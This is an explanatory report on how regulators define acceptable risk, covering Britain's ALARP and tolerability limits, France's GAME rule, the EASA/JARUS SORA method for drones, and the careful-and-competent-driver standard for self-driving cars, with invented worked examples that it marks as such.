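# How regulators set acceptable risk for self-driving cars, drones and surgical robots, and what could carry over to AI agents

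## What acceptable risk means and who decides it

Acceptable risk is the danger that a regulator allows to remain in a product or activity, given its benefits and the alternatives. Regulators developed the idea for power stations, railways, chemical plants and medicines, and have since had to apply it to autonomous agents, which are machines or programs that choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one. Self-driving cars and drones are the clearest examples. Surgical robots are a related case, although surgeons still steer most of them, because regulators have also had to weigh their skill against their failures. Regulators now face the same question, with far fewer precedents, about general-purpose AI agents, which are AI systems that are built on a broadly capable model and use software tools to pursue many kinds of task.

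Nobody can make a self-driving car, drone or surgical robot perfectly safe, so requiring perfect safety would amount to a ban. Regulators therefore need to decide how much risk is acceptable. They have several methods for doing this, which do not always lead to the same result.

### Hazard, harm and risk

A hazard is anything that can cause harm. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives the example of water on a staircase. Harm is injury to people, loss of property or damage to the environment. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a rare catastrophe and frequent bruises can each be a serious risk or a small one, depending on how likely and how severe they are.

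*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) breaks the probability of harm from a self-driving car into three parts: how often the car misbehaves, how much of its time it spends where misbehaviour could hurt someone, and how often nobody manages to prevent the harm. Suppose a car fails to brake properly once in 10,000 hours, a pedestrian is in its path 1% of the time, and evasive action fails in one case out of ten. If the three are independent, the car hits a pedestrian about once in 10 million hours. An engineer can lower that rate by building better brakes, and a regulator can do so by keeping the car away from pedestrians. The risk that remains after all such measures is called the residual risk.

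Individual risk is the chance that one exposed person comes to harm, usually over a year. Collective risk is the harm across everyone exposed, including the chance that many people die at once. A one-in-a-million annual risk of death may seem negligible to any one person, but across 60 million people it means 60 deaths a year. An average can also hide much higher risks for some people. According to HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), the annual risk of death from gas in Great Britain in the late 1990s was about 1 in 1.5 million. HSE stepped up enforcement anyway, because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and leaving their tenants, often young people, at much higher risk than average.

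### Four rules for drawing the line

The simplest rule is a fixed ceiling, where the regulator sets a maximum level of risk and rejects anything above it. American nuclear operators must show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below one in 10,000 per year, according to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*; the French limit is one in 100,000. Aviation authorities set comparable targets for drones per flight hour. HSE traces ceilings to a principle of equity, under which everyone has a right to some level of protection no matter what others would gain. It warns that regulators applying such a limit tend to reason from worst cases, overestimate the risk and require safety measures that cost too much. The tenfold gap between the French and American limits also suggests that choosing the number is a political decision.

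French regulators judge a new transport system by comparing it with an existing one. Railway engineers call this rule GAMAB, *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"), which an article in the trade journal Global Railway Review describes as comparison with an equivalent reference system. French law now applies a near-identical rule to automated road transport, called GAME, with *équivalent* in place of *aussi bon*. The state's technical service for guided transport (STRMTG) explains the method in its *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025). "Overall" means that a designer may make up for a weakness in one part of the system with a gain in another. But nobody may count the lives saved when travellers switch from cars to the new service. STRMTG's companion guide for trams and metros, *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME (Globalement au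 moins équivalent)* (2022), says that counting those lives would make future systems less safe. It also forbids designers to offset a higher risk of derailments or other mass accidents with fewer accidents to individuals.

The weak point of any such comparison is the reference. For automated road transport, STRMTG wants the reference to be another automated system with at least two years in service and a good record, and it expects the new system to reflect later advances in engineering. If no suitable reference exists, as is normal for a new technology, the applicant must instead analyze each risk in detail.

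British law instead requires employers to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal explained that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it, and may stop only when the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because a measure can be compulsory even when its costs exceed its benefits. The Health and Safety Executive gives the example that spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people clearly is not. There is no formula for the cases in between, though the larger the initial risk, the greater the disproportion must be before the employer can stop. Inspectors usually check whether the employer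 follows recognised good practice rather than doing the calculation.

HSE also puts boundaries around the bargaining:

| Yearly risk of death to an individual | HSE's treatment |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them | Unacceptable whatever the benefits, save in exceptional cases |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable, if as low as reasonably practicable |
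| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable; HSE usually seeks no further action |

HSE deliberately distinguishes "tolerable" risks from "acceptable" ones. It calls a risk "tolerable" if society puts up with it to secure some benefit, trusting that someone is controlling it, and keeps "acceptable" for less troubling risks. Most other regulators use "acceptable" for both. HSE also sets a collective limit for mass accidents. The chance of an event that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site should be no more than 1 in 5,000 a year.

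These figures were largely based on risks people already tolerated. The consultancy Risktec reports that 1 in 1,000 was roughly the risk to high-risk groups in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing. The 50-death limit comes from a cluster of industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. After Parliament discussed the risk from these plants, ministers judged it just tolerable. HSE concedes that the individual limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, for example, the death rate in construction was 1 in 21,438. Even so, in June 2025 HSE did not intend to change the principles of tolerability, though it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors.

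The remaining rule, used mainly by medical regulators, is to weigh benefit against risk. An operation that kills one patient in twenty may be worth approving if the disease would otherwise kill half of them. HSE objects that balancing alone sets no upper limit on risk and leaves out ethical considerations that have no price. Balancing is also easiest to defend when the same person bears the risk and gets the benefit, as a patient does. When the benefit goes to one group and the deaths fall on another, a decision can look indefensible even if the total benefit outweighs the risk.

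### One machine, four verdicts

An invented case illustrates the differences. A town of 10,000 people is considering driverless shuttles. Engineers expect the shuttles to kill one resident every five years, or 0.2 a year, with half the deaths by day and half by night. Human-driven minibuses, which currently run only by day, kill half as many people per kilometre. Extra sensors would cut deaths from the shuttles by a quarter and cost £150,000 a year. Doctors expect the night shuttles to save one life every two years by getting patients to a hospital they cannot otherwise reach in time.

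| Rule | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year | 0.2 deaths among 10,000 people is 1 in 50,000 each | Approve |
| No worse than the minibuses | Twice as many deaths per kilometre | Refuse |
| ALARP | The sensors prevent 0.05 deaths a year, worth £100,000 at £2 million per life; the cost is 1.5 times the benefit, hardly a gross disproportion | Approve once the sensors are fitted |
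| Benefit against risk | By night, 0.5 lives saved against 0.1 lost; by day, 0.05 more deaths than with minibuses, in return for cheaper fares | Approve for night use only |

The verdicts could also change under different assumptions. If half the deaths were among the 500 people who live along one narrow street, their individual risk would be 1 in 5,000, which is above the limit the shuttles had seemed to meet. Even with the sensors fitted, the shuttles would kill 50% more people than minibuses over the same distance, so an inspector who regarded a human driver as established good practice would probably refuse them under ALARP as well. If the shuttles got people out of their cars and so prevented other road deaths, a regulator balancing benefit against risk would count those lives, but a French regulator could not.

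### Chosen and imposed risks

People seem to mind having risks imposed on them, as the shuttles were on the residents of the narrow street. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr used statistics on past behaviour to infer what risks society would accept, and concluded that people accept risks about a thousand times greater from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them. *Facts and Fears* (2009), a summary of later work by the psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, describes Starr's hypothesis and notes that newer research had cast doubt on accepted views.

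In 1978, Fischhoff and colleagues instead asked people directly what risks they would accept. Members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses considered 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to handguns. One group rated the risk of each and the other rated the benefit. Both groups also rated how much safer each would have to be to be acceptable, and nine qualities such as whether exposure was voluntary and whether a person could control the risk. Two factors, dread and unfamiliarity, explained most of the pattern in those qualities. People also accepted somewhat more risk where they saw more benefit, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.31 in the two groups.

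*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online and did not find that last result, the link between benefit and acceptable risk. The ranking of risks had barely changed in 35 years, but dread now had more to do with exposure being involuntary and uncontrollable. The sample was small and some answers were odd. Participants ranked handguns as the most dangerous item on the list but found their risk about right, while those who had rated risks wanted skiing to be twelve times safer. Still, the study casts doubt on the assumption that the public accepts more risk in return for more benefit, as a regulator does. Participants also wanted motor vehicles to be roughly five to eight times safer than they are, which suggests that a self-driving car only as safe as today's traffic would not satisfy them.

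It is hard to tell from the survey whether people object to having a risk imposed on them or to lacking control over it, because the two were closely correlated. The distinction matters little for bystanders, since both apply to them. A patient consents to surgery and stands to gain from it, and a passenger chooses to get into the car. Someone walking beneath a drone has not chosen the risk, cannot control it and may gain nothing from the flight. Regulators therefore treat bystanders separately. HSE's ceiling for the public is ten times stricter than its ceiling for workers, and the French rule lists third parties alongside users and staff.

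### How usefulness enters a safety rule

Medical regulators openly weigh usefulness against harm. Other regulators often account for usefulness less visibly, through how strict a safety standard they set. They ask self-driving cars to match a good human driver, which is well short of never crashing, partly because roads without self-driving cars are dangerous too. Nolte and colleagues add that a car designed to be extremely cautious would sacrifice the mobility that people want it for.

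Whether a regulator should wait for safer self-driving cars depends partly on whether manufacturers would keep improving them after early approval. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some country, self-driving cars available now would kill 900, and a version three years away would kill 500. Waiting for the better version would mean 300 more deaths over those three years. If manufacturers would have improved the cars anyway, the wait gains nothing, but if early approval would have removed their reason to improve, waiting saves 400 lives in every later year. People who agree on all the safety figures can still disagree about how early approval would affect manufacturers.

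A regulator can also keep the same limit on acceptable risk and restrict where and how the machine operates. A shuttle that is too dangerous for a city centre may be safe enough at walking pace on a closed campus, because it spends less time near people it could hurt. A system's operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which it is designed to work, such as roads, speeds and weather. Narrowing the domain can make the shuttle safe enough, but it also reduces the number of people the shuttle serves.

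### Who decides

Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk and developers have to prove that they meet it. The argument over how much say the public should have is older. HSE traces its use of "tolerable" to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The inquiry's inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, wrote in 1986 that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk".

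For cars, the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum that writes vehicle regulations for many countries. The European Commission builds on these regulations for the EU, and in Britain the Department for Transport is responsible for the rules under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. All three rely on approval before sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal standards and can order recalls. For drones, JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, drafts recommendations that bodies such as the EU's aviation agency (EASA) can turn into binding rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American airspace. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates surgical robots in the United States. In the EU, independent "notified bodies" assess them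 under the Medical Device Regulation. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and similar bodies write technical standards for all these fields, which are voluntary until a regulator or a court relies on them.

The central phrase in the UN and EU vehicle rules is "unreasonable risk", which means an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. Nolte and colleagues point out that neither set of rules defines "risk" itself, so it is unclear whether the term covers anything besides physical injury, such as traffic violations or blocked roads.

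Nolte and colleagues criticize the German regulation on autonomous vehicles most harshly. One paragraph forbids any operation that endangers life and limb, which no vehicle could satisfy. Another allows the ordinary risk of local traffic. An annex calls for tests showing that the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones. A manufacturer could meet the second standard and fail the other two, and might need a court to learn which one applies. Nolte and colleagues prefer the British Act, in which a vehicle travels "safely" if it travels to "an acceptably safe standard". That wording at least allows for some remaining risk, and the Act leaves the Secretary of State to specify how much.

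## Numerical limits on deaths per flight hour for drones

Under European rules, a drone operator planning anything riskier than routine flights must show that its drones would kill fewer than one person on the ground per million flight hours. This limit comes from the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a ten-step method whose current version is JARUS's *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024). EASA adopted that version, with small changes, in September 2025. According to *SRM Methodology SORA*, a paper from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, JARUS created the method because the rules for conventional aircraft were too burdensome for drones and national drone rules differed.

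### Three categories of drone flight

EU law sorts drone flights into three categories by risk. In the open category, a pilot who keeps to fixed limits needs no authorisation. One set of limits in the rules on *UAS operations in the 'open' and 'specific' categories* requires the pilot to reasonably expect to endanger no uninvolved person. Flights outside the open category's limits, such as deliveries beyond the pilot's sight, usually fall into the specific category. The operator needs an authorisation from the national aviation authority and normally applies with a SORA, although ready-made assessments exist for some common flights. The certified category covers flights that carry people or highly dangerous goods, and any flight too risky for SORA. Regulators approve aircraft in this category much as they approve crewed ones.

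EASA's *AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), which contains the European text of SORA, states that the target is equivalent in all three categories. Flights in every category must therefore be equally safe, but the amount of evidence a regulator wants before the flight depends on the category.

### The targets and whom they protect

| Harm | Limit | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a person on the ground | Fewer than 1 per million flight hours | Everywhere |
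| Mid-air collision with a crewed aircraft | Fewer than 1 per 10 million flight hours | Mainly uncontrolled airspace, where pilots look out for one another |
| Mid-air collision with a crewed aircraft | 1 per billion flight hours | Mainly controlled airspace, where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart |

JARUS matched these figures to crewed aviation so that drones would pose no greater risk to outsiders than crewed aircraft already do, a level EASA treats as socially acceptable. The ceiling is therefore comparative, much like the French GAME rule. British law explicitly requires a target equivalent to the safety of crewed aviation. The UK Civil Aviation Authority accepts the JARUS figures for now in *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, but says it is working with JARUS to update the accident data and check the assumptions behind them.

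The targets cover only people who have no part in the flight, such as passers-by. They exclude participants, such as a film crew that has agreed to work beneath a drone. EASA expects participants to give informed consent. EASA counts only deaths, partly because authorities learn of almost all of them.

A limit per flight hour does not cap the number of people that drones kill in a year, or the risk to any one person. If 500 people lived around a delivery depot, with an average of 11 drones above them day and night, the drones would fly nearly 100,000 hours a year. At exactly the target rate, they would kill one resident about every ten years. Each resident's annual risk would be about 1 in 5,000, twice HSE's limit for members of the public, even though every flight met the drone target.

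### Ground risk

The operator starts by describing the flight and marking out the area where the drone might come down, including a buffer around the planned route. It then looks up a ground risk class, which depends on the drone's size, the top speed its designer allows and the highest population density in that area. These are the classes for drones up to eight metres across:

| People per km² | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
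|---|---|---|---|
| No outsiders (controlled ground) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 5,000 (suburbs) | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 50,000 (city centres) | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Over 50,000 (crowds) | 7 | 8 | Outside SORA |

Below the first row, each step down means ten times as many people per square kilometre. Each step to the right means ten times the crash area, the patch of ground where a falling drone could kill someone. The class therefore goes up by one whenever the number of people in the crash area goes up tenfold.

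EASA's *Guidelines for the Assessment of the Critical Area of an Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) explain how JARUS estimates the critical area. The model assumes a drone glides down at 35 degrees towards people who are 1.8 metres tall and 0.6 metres wide. The drone is low enough to hit someone over the last 2.6 metres of its horizontal travel. A drone one metre wide would hit anyone standing within 0.8 metres of the centre of its path. That strip, plus a half-circle where the drone lands, comes to about 5 square metres. EASA's table uses 6.5 square metres for all drones up to a metre across. Larger drones can also kill people by sliding along the ground after landing. The table uses 65 square metres for drones up to three metres across and 650 for those up to eight.

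Such steps can produce odd results. The Drone Industry Association Switzerland complained to EASA that its calculation tool gives a 1.01-metre drone a much larger crash area than a 1.00-metre one. Operators can avoid some of these jumps by calculating the crash area for their own drone. In EASA's example, a drone 3.4 metres across has a calculated crash area of only 62 square metres, so its operator may use the three-metre column.

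The operator can then lower the class by reducing the risk, with each reduction of roughly 90% lowering it by one. Flying a light drone where most people are indoors lowers it by one or two classes, as does flying when few people are about. Using observers on the ground to watch for people lowers it by one. A parachute can lower it by one or two, but only with good evidence. EASA grades each measure's "robustness" as the lower of two scores: how well the measure works and how surely the operator can prove it. Low robustness requires only the operator's own declaration, medium requires supporting evidence, and high requires the authority or a body it has designated to verify the claim. A parachute backed only by the operator's declaration therefore has low robustness and doesn't lower the class, however well it works.

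Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA) has adapted the classes to the country's sparsely populated interior. Its *SORA 2.0 ground risk assessment* (2024) adds a population density band for places with less than one person per two square kilometres, because the existing bands overstated the risk there. CASA also lowers the class by one, two or three when the number of people at risk is cut by 90%, 99% or 99.9%, respectively.

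### Air risk and the six assurance levels

The air risk class, from a to d, reflects how often the drone would meet crewed aircraft. It depends on altitude, whether controllers manage the airspace, and whether an airport or city is nearby. Class a is for airspace that crewed aircraft hardly ever use, such as parts of northern Sweden. Operators can lower the class by flying at quiet times or within tighter boundaries. They must then deal with the remaining risk during the flight by keeping the drone in sight or using equipment that detects and avoids other aircraft. The collision targets rest on rougher estimates than the ground target because these classes are qualitative and, as EASA warns, special events can invalidate the traffic assumptions behind them.

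The ground and air classes together give the Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL), from I to VI. A flight whose ground class is still above 7 after reductions belongs in the certified category. For the rest, the levels are:

| Air class | Ground class 2 or lower | Ground class 3 | Ground class 4 | Ground class 5 | Ground class 6 | Ground class 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
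| b | II | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| c | IV | IV | IV | IV | V | VI |
| d | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI |

Each level stands for a maximum rate of losing control. Loss of control includes crashes, unplanned emergency shutdowns of the flight and any situation whose outcome, in EASA's words, "highly relies on providence". In a Dutch guide, *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment*, the maximum rate falls tenfold with each level, so it is once in 100 flight hours at level II, once in 10,000 at level IV and once in a million at level VI.

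The operator must meet up to 17 safety objectives rather than prove that rate from flight records, which would take an enormous amount of flying at the higher levels. The objectives cover matters such as crew training, maintenance, radio links and recovery from human error. At level I the operator has to show compliance with only eight, all at low robustness, while level VI requires all 17 at high robustness. Design checks also become stricter. National authorities may accept the designer's own statement up to level III, but level IV requires a design verification report from EASA, and levels V and VI require a type certificate, as for crewed aircraft.

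EASA says that the list of objectives reflects the experience of many experts and that the assurance level "is not quantitative". The method therefore starts from a numerical target but relies on experts to judge which practices will achieve it.

### Keeping the drone in its area

An out-of-control drone may also fly away and crash somewhere more crowded, so SORA sets containment requirements based on how many people live next to the approved area. The operator assesses the surrounding land as far as the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 kilometres and a maximum of 35. The operator also checks for large outdoor crowds within one kilometre.

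In EASA's example, a 2.5-metre drone with a top speed of 30 metres per second could fly 5.4 kilometres in three minutes. It operates at level III, and its surroundings are mostly rural and suburban, with 1,000 to 4,000 people per square kilometre. Low containment is enough if the average density of those surroundings stays below 50,000 people per square kilometre and no crowd of more than 40,000 gathers nearby. At level II, the same drone would need medium containment under the same limits, because it could lose control ten times as often. A cheap drone flying over empty fields may therefore need strong containment if there is a city nearby.

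### A worked example

The mathematics behind the ground classes is in Annex F to SORA. Michel Allouche, a commenter in EASA's *Comment-Response Document* on reliability limits for high-risk drones, restates its central idea: the target equals the rate of losing control multiplied by the chance that a loss of control kills someone. Rearranged, this becomes:

*Allowed loss-of-control rate = target ÷ (population density × crash area × chance of death if the drone hits someone)*

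A small delivery drone with a crash area of 6.5 square metres, flying over a suburb with 5,000 people per square kilometre (0.005 per square metre), would hit an average of 0.0325 people per crash. *Data-driven risk analysis of unmanned aircraft system operations* (2022), a study of flights over Seoul, gives an 8–10% chance of death for a person hit by a 1.1-kilogram drone falling 20 metres. At 10%, each crash would cause an average of 0.00325 deaths. Dividing a limit of one death per million flight hours by 0.00325 gives about 0.0003 allowed losses of control per flight hour, or one in 3,250 hours.

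Over a city centre with ten times the population density, the drone could lose control no more than once every 32,500 hours. The requirement would be ten times stricter again if the drone killed everyone it hit. The last column below shows the rate for the assurance level assigned to a one-metre drone in quiet airspace, with no reductions.

| People per km² | Hours per loss of control if 1 hit in 10 kills | Hours if every hit kills | SORA level and its rate |
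|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 325 | 3,250 | III: once in 1,000 hours |
| 5,000 | 3,250 | 32,500 | IV: once in 10,000 hours |
| 50,000 | 32,500 | 325,000 | V: once in 100,000 hours |

For the light drone, the SORA levels are about three times stricter than the target requires. If every hit is fatal, they are about three times too lenient at the top of each density band, although a level IV drone would just meet the target at 1,500 people per square kilometre. Classes that increase by factors of ten cannot match the target much more closely. The calculation assumes that everyone is outdoors and that the drone loses control exactly as often as its level allows.

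### Average or peak population

A drone's route often crosses both empty and crowded land, and SORA uses the population density of the most crowded part. The consultancy Egis reports in *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem* that operators used to average the density over the whole flight, and the choice can change the result considerably.

An hour's flight might spend 55 minutes over farmland with 40 people per square kilometre and five minutes over a town with 4,000. The average density is 370, which would put a one-metre drone in ground class 4 and, in quiet airspace, at level III. The peak density puts it in class 5 and at level IV, so the operator needs a drone whose design EASA has verified. If the operator could use the average, the drone would be allowed to lose control once in 1,000 hours. With a 10% chance of death per hit, the whole flight would cause only about a quarter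 of the deaths the target allows, but during the five minutes over the town the drone would kill people at 2.6 times the target rate.

Averaging makes sense if the only aim is to limit total deaths, because it counts every minute of the flight. But it also lets an operator offset the risk to townspeople with time spent over empty fields, which doesn't make the townspeople any safer. According to Egis, Annex F treats averaging as better suited to crewed aviation, where the people most at risk are on board for the whole flight. EASA does use the average for the land around the approved area, because it assumes a runaway drone could head in any direction.

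Even the peak population density is an average over one square of a map. EASA suggests squares 200 metres wide for flights up to 152 metres high, and 2,000 metres wide for flights up to 1,524 metres. A housing estate with 1,600 residents that fills a 200-metre square has a density of 40,000 people per square kilometre. If the estate is the only housing in a 2,000-metre square, the density is only 400, which is two ground classes lower. Larger squares make sense for higher flights because a drone that fails at a greater height can come down over a wider area.

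The maps can also be wrong at certain times. EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) points out that census maps typically show shopping and industrial areas as unpopulated, although these areas can be crowded during the day. Authorities can assign them a high density and let operators claim extra reductions for flying when the areas are empty. EASA's maps for operators give a single figure for each area, though later versions may add layers for different times. The Seoul study already used population figures that vary through the day, and marked airspace as restricted wherever the risk exceeded one in 10 million per flight hour.

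### Harms the target leaves out

Article 11 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), the law behind SORA, requires operators to consider how far a flight could endanger "third parties or property on the ground", but SORA's figures cover only deaths. A small drone above a remote electricity substation would be in a low ground risk class because hardly anyone lives there, even if a crash could cut off power to a hospital.

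EASA leaves out damage to critical infrastructure because it is hard to quantify and countries differ in how seriously they take it. It recommends a separate assessment with the organisations that run the infrastructure. SORA also excludes privacy, environmental damage and collisions between drones, although national authorities may consider other harms. These exclusions keep the calculation simple, but a flight can meet the target and still be unacceptable because of harms the target does not measure.

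The omission of cybersecurity is harder to defend, because an attack can kill people too. JARUS had included detailed cybersecurity requirements, but EASA removed them as disproportionate and now recommends a vulnerability assessment, particularly above level III. An attacker who took over a fleet could crash many drones at once, and a failure rate estimated from separate accidents is a poor measure of that danger. A shared software fault could have a similar effect. For drones that fly in formation, such as those in light shows, EASA recommends looking for failures that could affect them all at once.

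### The dispute over one in 100 million

In 2024 EASA consulted on how manufacturers should show that drones for level V and VI operations are reliable enough. It proposed limits on how often each "catastrophic failure condition", a technical failure likely to kill at least one person, could occur. The limits were once per 10 million flight hours at level V and once per 100 million at level VI. EASA received 106 comments from 12 commenters, several of whom objected that the limits were arbitrary or stricter than those for crewed aircraft.

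The drone association UAV DACH asked why a limit of 10^-8 was necessary when the overall target was only one death per million flight hours. Thales, an aerospace and defence company, pointed out that the same limit applies to crewed light aircraft over 2.7 tonnes, while these drones weigh no more than 600 kilograms. The engineering firm ANZEN noted that EASA wanted a more rigorous development process for these drones than for a small air taxi with one passenger, although a crash of the air taxi would certainly kill someone.

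EASA replied by publishing its derivation:

| Step | Level V | Level VI |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths allowed | 1 in 1 million hours | 1 in 1 million hours |
| Losses of control allowed | 1 in 100,000 hours | 1 in 1 million hours |
| Share due to technical failures | 10% | 10% |
| Technical losses of control allowed | 1 in 1 million hours | 1 in 10 million hours |
| Number of catastrophic failure conditions | 10 | 10 |
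| Limit for each condition | 1 in 10 million hours | 1 in 100 million hours |

This answers UAV DACH, since 10^-8 is the allowance for a single failure condition, not the whole drone. But the result depends heavily on the 10% share and the ten conditions. Allouche had calculated in his comment that the level VI limit would be one in a billion with 100 conditions, and one in 10 million if technical failures caused every loss of control. EASA took the ten conditions from a traditional assumption about small crewed aircraft. It concedes that technical failures may account for more than 10% of losses of control in highly automated drones, but says there are no data to support another figure. It plans to review both numbers as accident data accumulate.

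The two assumptions could be wrong in opposite directions. If technical failures cause most losses of control, the 10% share makes the limit stricter than the target requires. If a complex drone has 100 catastrophic failure conditions, each just within the limit, technical failures alone would use up its whole allowance of one loss of control per million hours. EASA assumes that the share and the number of conditions rise together, in which case the errors would partly cancel. Several commenters suggested capping the combined rate of these failures for the whole drone instead. EASA rejected this because manufacturers wouldn't know whether they had complied until the end of the project, and because regulators deal with faults one at a time once an aircraft is in service.

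EASA has a stronger case on the comparison with crewed aircraft. Reliability limits for crewed aircraft mainly protect the people on board. An earlier JARUS paper found that deaths on the ground were about 100 times rarer than fatal accidents. SORA, by contrast, assumes that a level VI drone will kill someone on the ground whenever it loses control. EASA adds that bystanders expect more safety than passengers do, which fits how people judge risks imposed on them.

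The dispute also showed that making drones as safe as crewed aircraft can mean different things. Older JARUS guidance allowed drones the same accident rate as comparable crewed aircraft, with a minimum standard of one accident in 10,000 flight hours for the lightest. SORA instead starts from deaths on the ground, and its level VI limit of one loss of control in a million hours is 100 times stricter. Both approaches use crewed aviation as their benchmark. EASA's limit follows from its target, but on present data a limit ten times higher or lower would be about as easy to defend.

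EASA kept the limits for catastrophic failures and relaxed only the development requirements for less serious ones. It also kept a warning that its guidance is not enough to show that a machine-learning component meets the limits. EASA therefore advises manufacturers that plan to use such a component to contact it early.

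## The careful human driver as the standard for self-driving cars

Unlike drone regulators, who start from a number of deaths per flight hour, British and UN regulators of self-driving cars start from the standard of a careful and competent driver. Such a driver has the skill to drive safely and takes the trouble to use it. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) says this is already the legal benchmark for human drivers in Britain. RoSPA's *Automated vehicles* (2025), a submission to the government from an accident-prevention charity, notes that courts apply it in cases of careless and dangerous driving.

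A regulator needs a more exact definition of a careful driver than a court does. A court looks back at how one person drove on one occasion, but a regulator has to decide beforehand whether software will drive well enough in thousands of cars.

### Four possible standards

Between December 2020 and March 2021, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission (2022), which advise on changes to the law, held the last of their consultations on automated vehicles. They asked which of three standards was most appropriate:

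- The car is as safe as a competent and careful driver.
- The car is as safe as a driver who never causes an at-fault crash.
- The car is, overall, safer than the average driver.

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had proposed another standard in 2017, under which regulators should license automated systems only if they are expected to cause less harm than human driving. The commission called this a "positive balance of risks", now usually called "positive risk balance" in English.

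A hypothetical fleet of driverless taxis shows how the four differ. The taxis cover 100 million miles a year, injure 60 people, and are at fault for ten of those injuries. Over the same distance, average drivers would injure 100 people and careful drivers 50. Half of the taxis' passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, at almost no risk.

| Standard | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Careful and competent driver | 60 injuries against 50 | Fail |
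| Driver who never causes an at-fault crash | 10 at-fault injuries against none | Fail |
| Average driver | 60 injuries against 100 | Pass |
| Positive risk balance | 60 injuries with the fleet, about 50 without it | Fail |

The last verdict depends on how the passengers would otherwise have travelled. If they would all have gone by car with an average driver, the fleet would prevent 40 injuries a year and pass.

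The at-fault standard is harsh on rare mistakes but lenient on crashes that other people start. A car that passes a school at the speed limit and hits a child who runs into the road may not be legally at fault, although a careful driver would have slowed down on seeing children on the pavement.

The Law Commission's *Responses to Automated Vehicles consultation paper 3* lists 117 responses to the consultation. According to the Department for Transport's later consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), respondents agreed that self-driving cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but on little else. The Urban Transport Group, which represents city transport authorities, thought that being safer than the average driver was intuitively the right aim but would be hard to measure. The Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission also heard that all three standards were too low,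 and that a standard should take account of who bears the risk. They left the choice of standard to ministers.

The UK government then proposed the careful and competent driver as the standard. Of those who responded, 56% were in favour and 39% against. The government reported that none of the opponents thought the standard was too strict. Some wanted a higher one, and others had understood it to be lower than ministers intended.

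### The British draft principles

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a Statement of Safety Principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and British roads should be safer with these vehicles than without them. The second aim is close to a positive risk balance.

In June 2026 the Department for Transport published a draft that would require self-driving cars to be only as safe as careful and competent drivers. The department argued that nobody had defined a higher standard, and that a higher one could burden manufacturers with requirements beyond the UN's planned regulation on automated driving systems, which uses the same benchmark. It said both problems would delay deployment and the safety gains it expects.

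The lack of a definition is a weak reason, because the lower standard has no agreed definition either. The Department's 2025 call for evidence did not produce one, and respondents named many of the same behaviours for both standards.

The draft lists ten principles for self-driving vehicles:

1. Obey traffic laws and the Highway Code.
2. Keep control of the vehicle at all times.
3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards early.
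4. Adapt to road and weather conditions.
5. Behave predictably and signal clearly.
6. Improve road safety for everyone.
7. Interact safely with other road users, especially those most at risk in a collision.
8. Respond safely to the emergency services.
9. Drive autonomously only within the limits of the design.
10. Suit the territory where the vehicle will operate.

The Secretary of State must have "particular regard" to these principles when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely, and must report every year on how well the fleet meets them. Most of the principles describe behaviour an examiner could watch for. The Department declined to add a numerical target, mainly because early British fleets will be too small for anyone to tell whether they have met it.

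Other authorities are turning to observable behaviour. The British agency that runs driving tests has worked with the vehicle certification agency to adapt the framework its driving examiners use to self-driving vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a stricter comparison for automated lane-keeping systems, in which a careful and competent driver is someone who drives well enough to start training as a driving examiner.

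The nearest thing to a British definition of a careful driver is in the notes to the tenth principle, which state that any comparison with human drivers should use data on British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". That describes an ordinary motorist driving well, which is a much easier standard to meet than that of a trainee examiner.

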